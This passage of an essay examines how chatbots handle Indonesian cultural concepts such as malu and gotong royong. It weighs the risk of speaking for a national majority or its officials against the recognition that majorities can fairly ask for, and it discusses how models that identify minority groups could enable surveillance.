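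Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about several concepts in English and Indonesian. Their answers about *pendidikan* (education) covered personal autonomy, critical thinking and jobs, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions emphasise. *Malu*, which translators often render as "shame", includes an awareness of one's place among other people, such as when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this when Barkin asked for a definition, but when a question only used the word, they treated *malu* as a private feeling to overcome with self-reflection and confidence. Barkin's essay gives typical responses without counting them, so it doesn't show how consistently the models answer this way.

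The values that Barkin finds missing include consensus, social harmony and collective family life. The essay presents them as Indonesian in general, with the hedge that they "tend to matter more" there, and names no region, religion or ethnic group within the country. One of its examples is *gotong royong*, or communal mutual help, which has an awkward history as a national value.

The idea of gotong royong has Javanese roots, and governments did much to make it a national one. Bowen (1986), in *On the Political Construction of Tradition*, traces how the phrase became a basis for arguments about authority, village society and the state's right to demand labour. Bowen compared East Java with the Gayo people of Aceh, in northern Sumatra, and found that villagers' responses to the national doctrine varied widely depending on local politics. *Gotong royong as social citizenship in Indonesia,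 1940s to 1990s* (2019) argues that state elites used the idea to control how people became citizens, while ordinary Indonesians stayed alert to misuse by corrupt officials.

A chatbot that described gotong royong as the timeless spirit of Indonesian villages would therefore repeat an official account. If a villager asked whether to give up a week's wages to help build a road, an answer that appealed only to communal harmony would support whoever ordered the work. The chatbot could usefully ask what the villager wants, a supposedly American question, and where the money for the road went.

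Malu has a similar complication. Tom Boellstorff, one of the anthropologists Barkin cites on the concept, wrote about it in connection with violent attacks on gay men in Indonesia. A gay Indonesian who feels malu about being seen with a partner could reasonably want help overcoming it, even though that is the individualist answer Barkin criticises.

Defending a national culture against Western bias can therefore mean speaking for its majority, or for the officials who defined it. Barkin's criticism of the models is still valid, and a chatbot shouldn't begin by advising someone in an ordinary family quarrel in Surabaya to cut off their relatives. But advice based on a national culture needs the same scrutiny as the Western advice it replaces. The chatbot could explain that relatives often settle such quarrels through an older intermediary, then ask whether anyone in the family is threatening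 or hurting the user. Phillips takes a similar view of arranged marriage. She thinks societies should make sure young people know about the alternatives and the help available, then accept an informed choice even if others wouldn't have made it.

### What majorities can fairly ask

Criticism of general descriptions of a country can go too far. Indonesians share a language, a school system and decades of public argument about phrases such as gotong royong, whatever the politics behind them. If someone asks what Indonesian weddings are like, a chatbot that replies only that customs vary is useless. A good answer can describe what is common and name an important exception.

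Majorities also have a claim to recognition. Muslims are the majority in Indonesia, but a chatbot that gives them American family advice misrecognises them, even if its Indonesian is flawless. Taylor's argument covers majorities because Herder's ideal applies to peoples as well as individuals.

Another objection is that constant attention to difference weakens solidarity. Phillips reports the political philosopher David Miller's argument that radical multiculturalism weakens the bonds that lead citizens to support the welfare state. Other scholars dispute this, and the argument is about public policy rather than chatbots. A chatbot's sentence about regional gifts is unlikely to reduce support for the welfare state. The worry is more serious for simulated surveys, because post-trained models exaggerate the differences between groups such as Republicans and Democrats. People who read the results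 could come to overestimate how much they differ from their fellow citizens.

### The risks of being visible

Some minorities would be worse off if a model distinguished them more from other groups. Residents of Los Angeles's Hispanic neighbourhoods, for example, might prefer a model with no information about them, because it would not rate their neighbourhoods as less safe than others.

Surveillance is a related risk. Gemini picked out nearly all Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon, and a hostile government could use the same ability to draw up lists of a minority's members. GPT-4o's failure to recognise Yezidis in Armenia, by contrast, would protect them from anyone looking for them. These are inferences from what the models can do, and the study that tested the models was about research methods.

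UNSSC notes that people have the right not to identify themselves with a minority if doing so would expose them to discrimination. Developers can respect this right and still improve how models portray minorities, because describing a group doesn't require guessing who belongs to it. For example, a chatbot can explain that Bangladeshi Hindus and Muslims use different words for a father's sister and let the user choose one, rather than infer the user's religion from their name.
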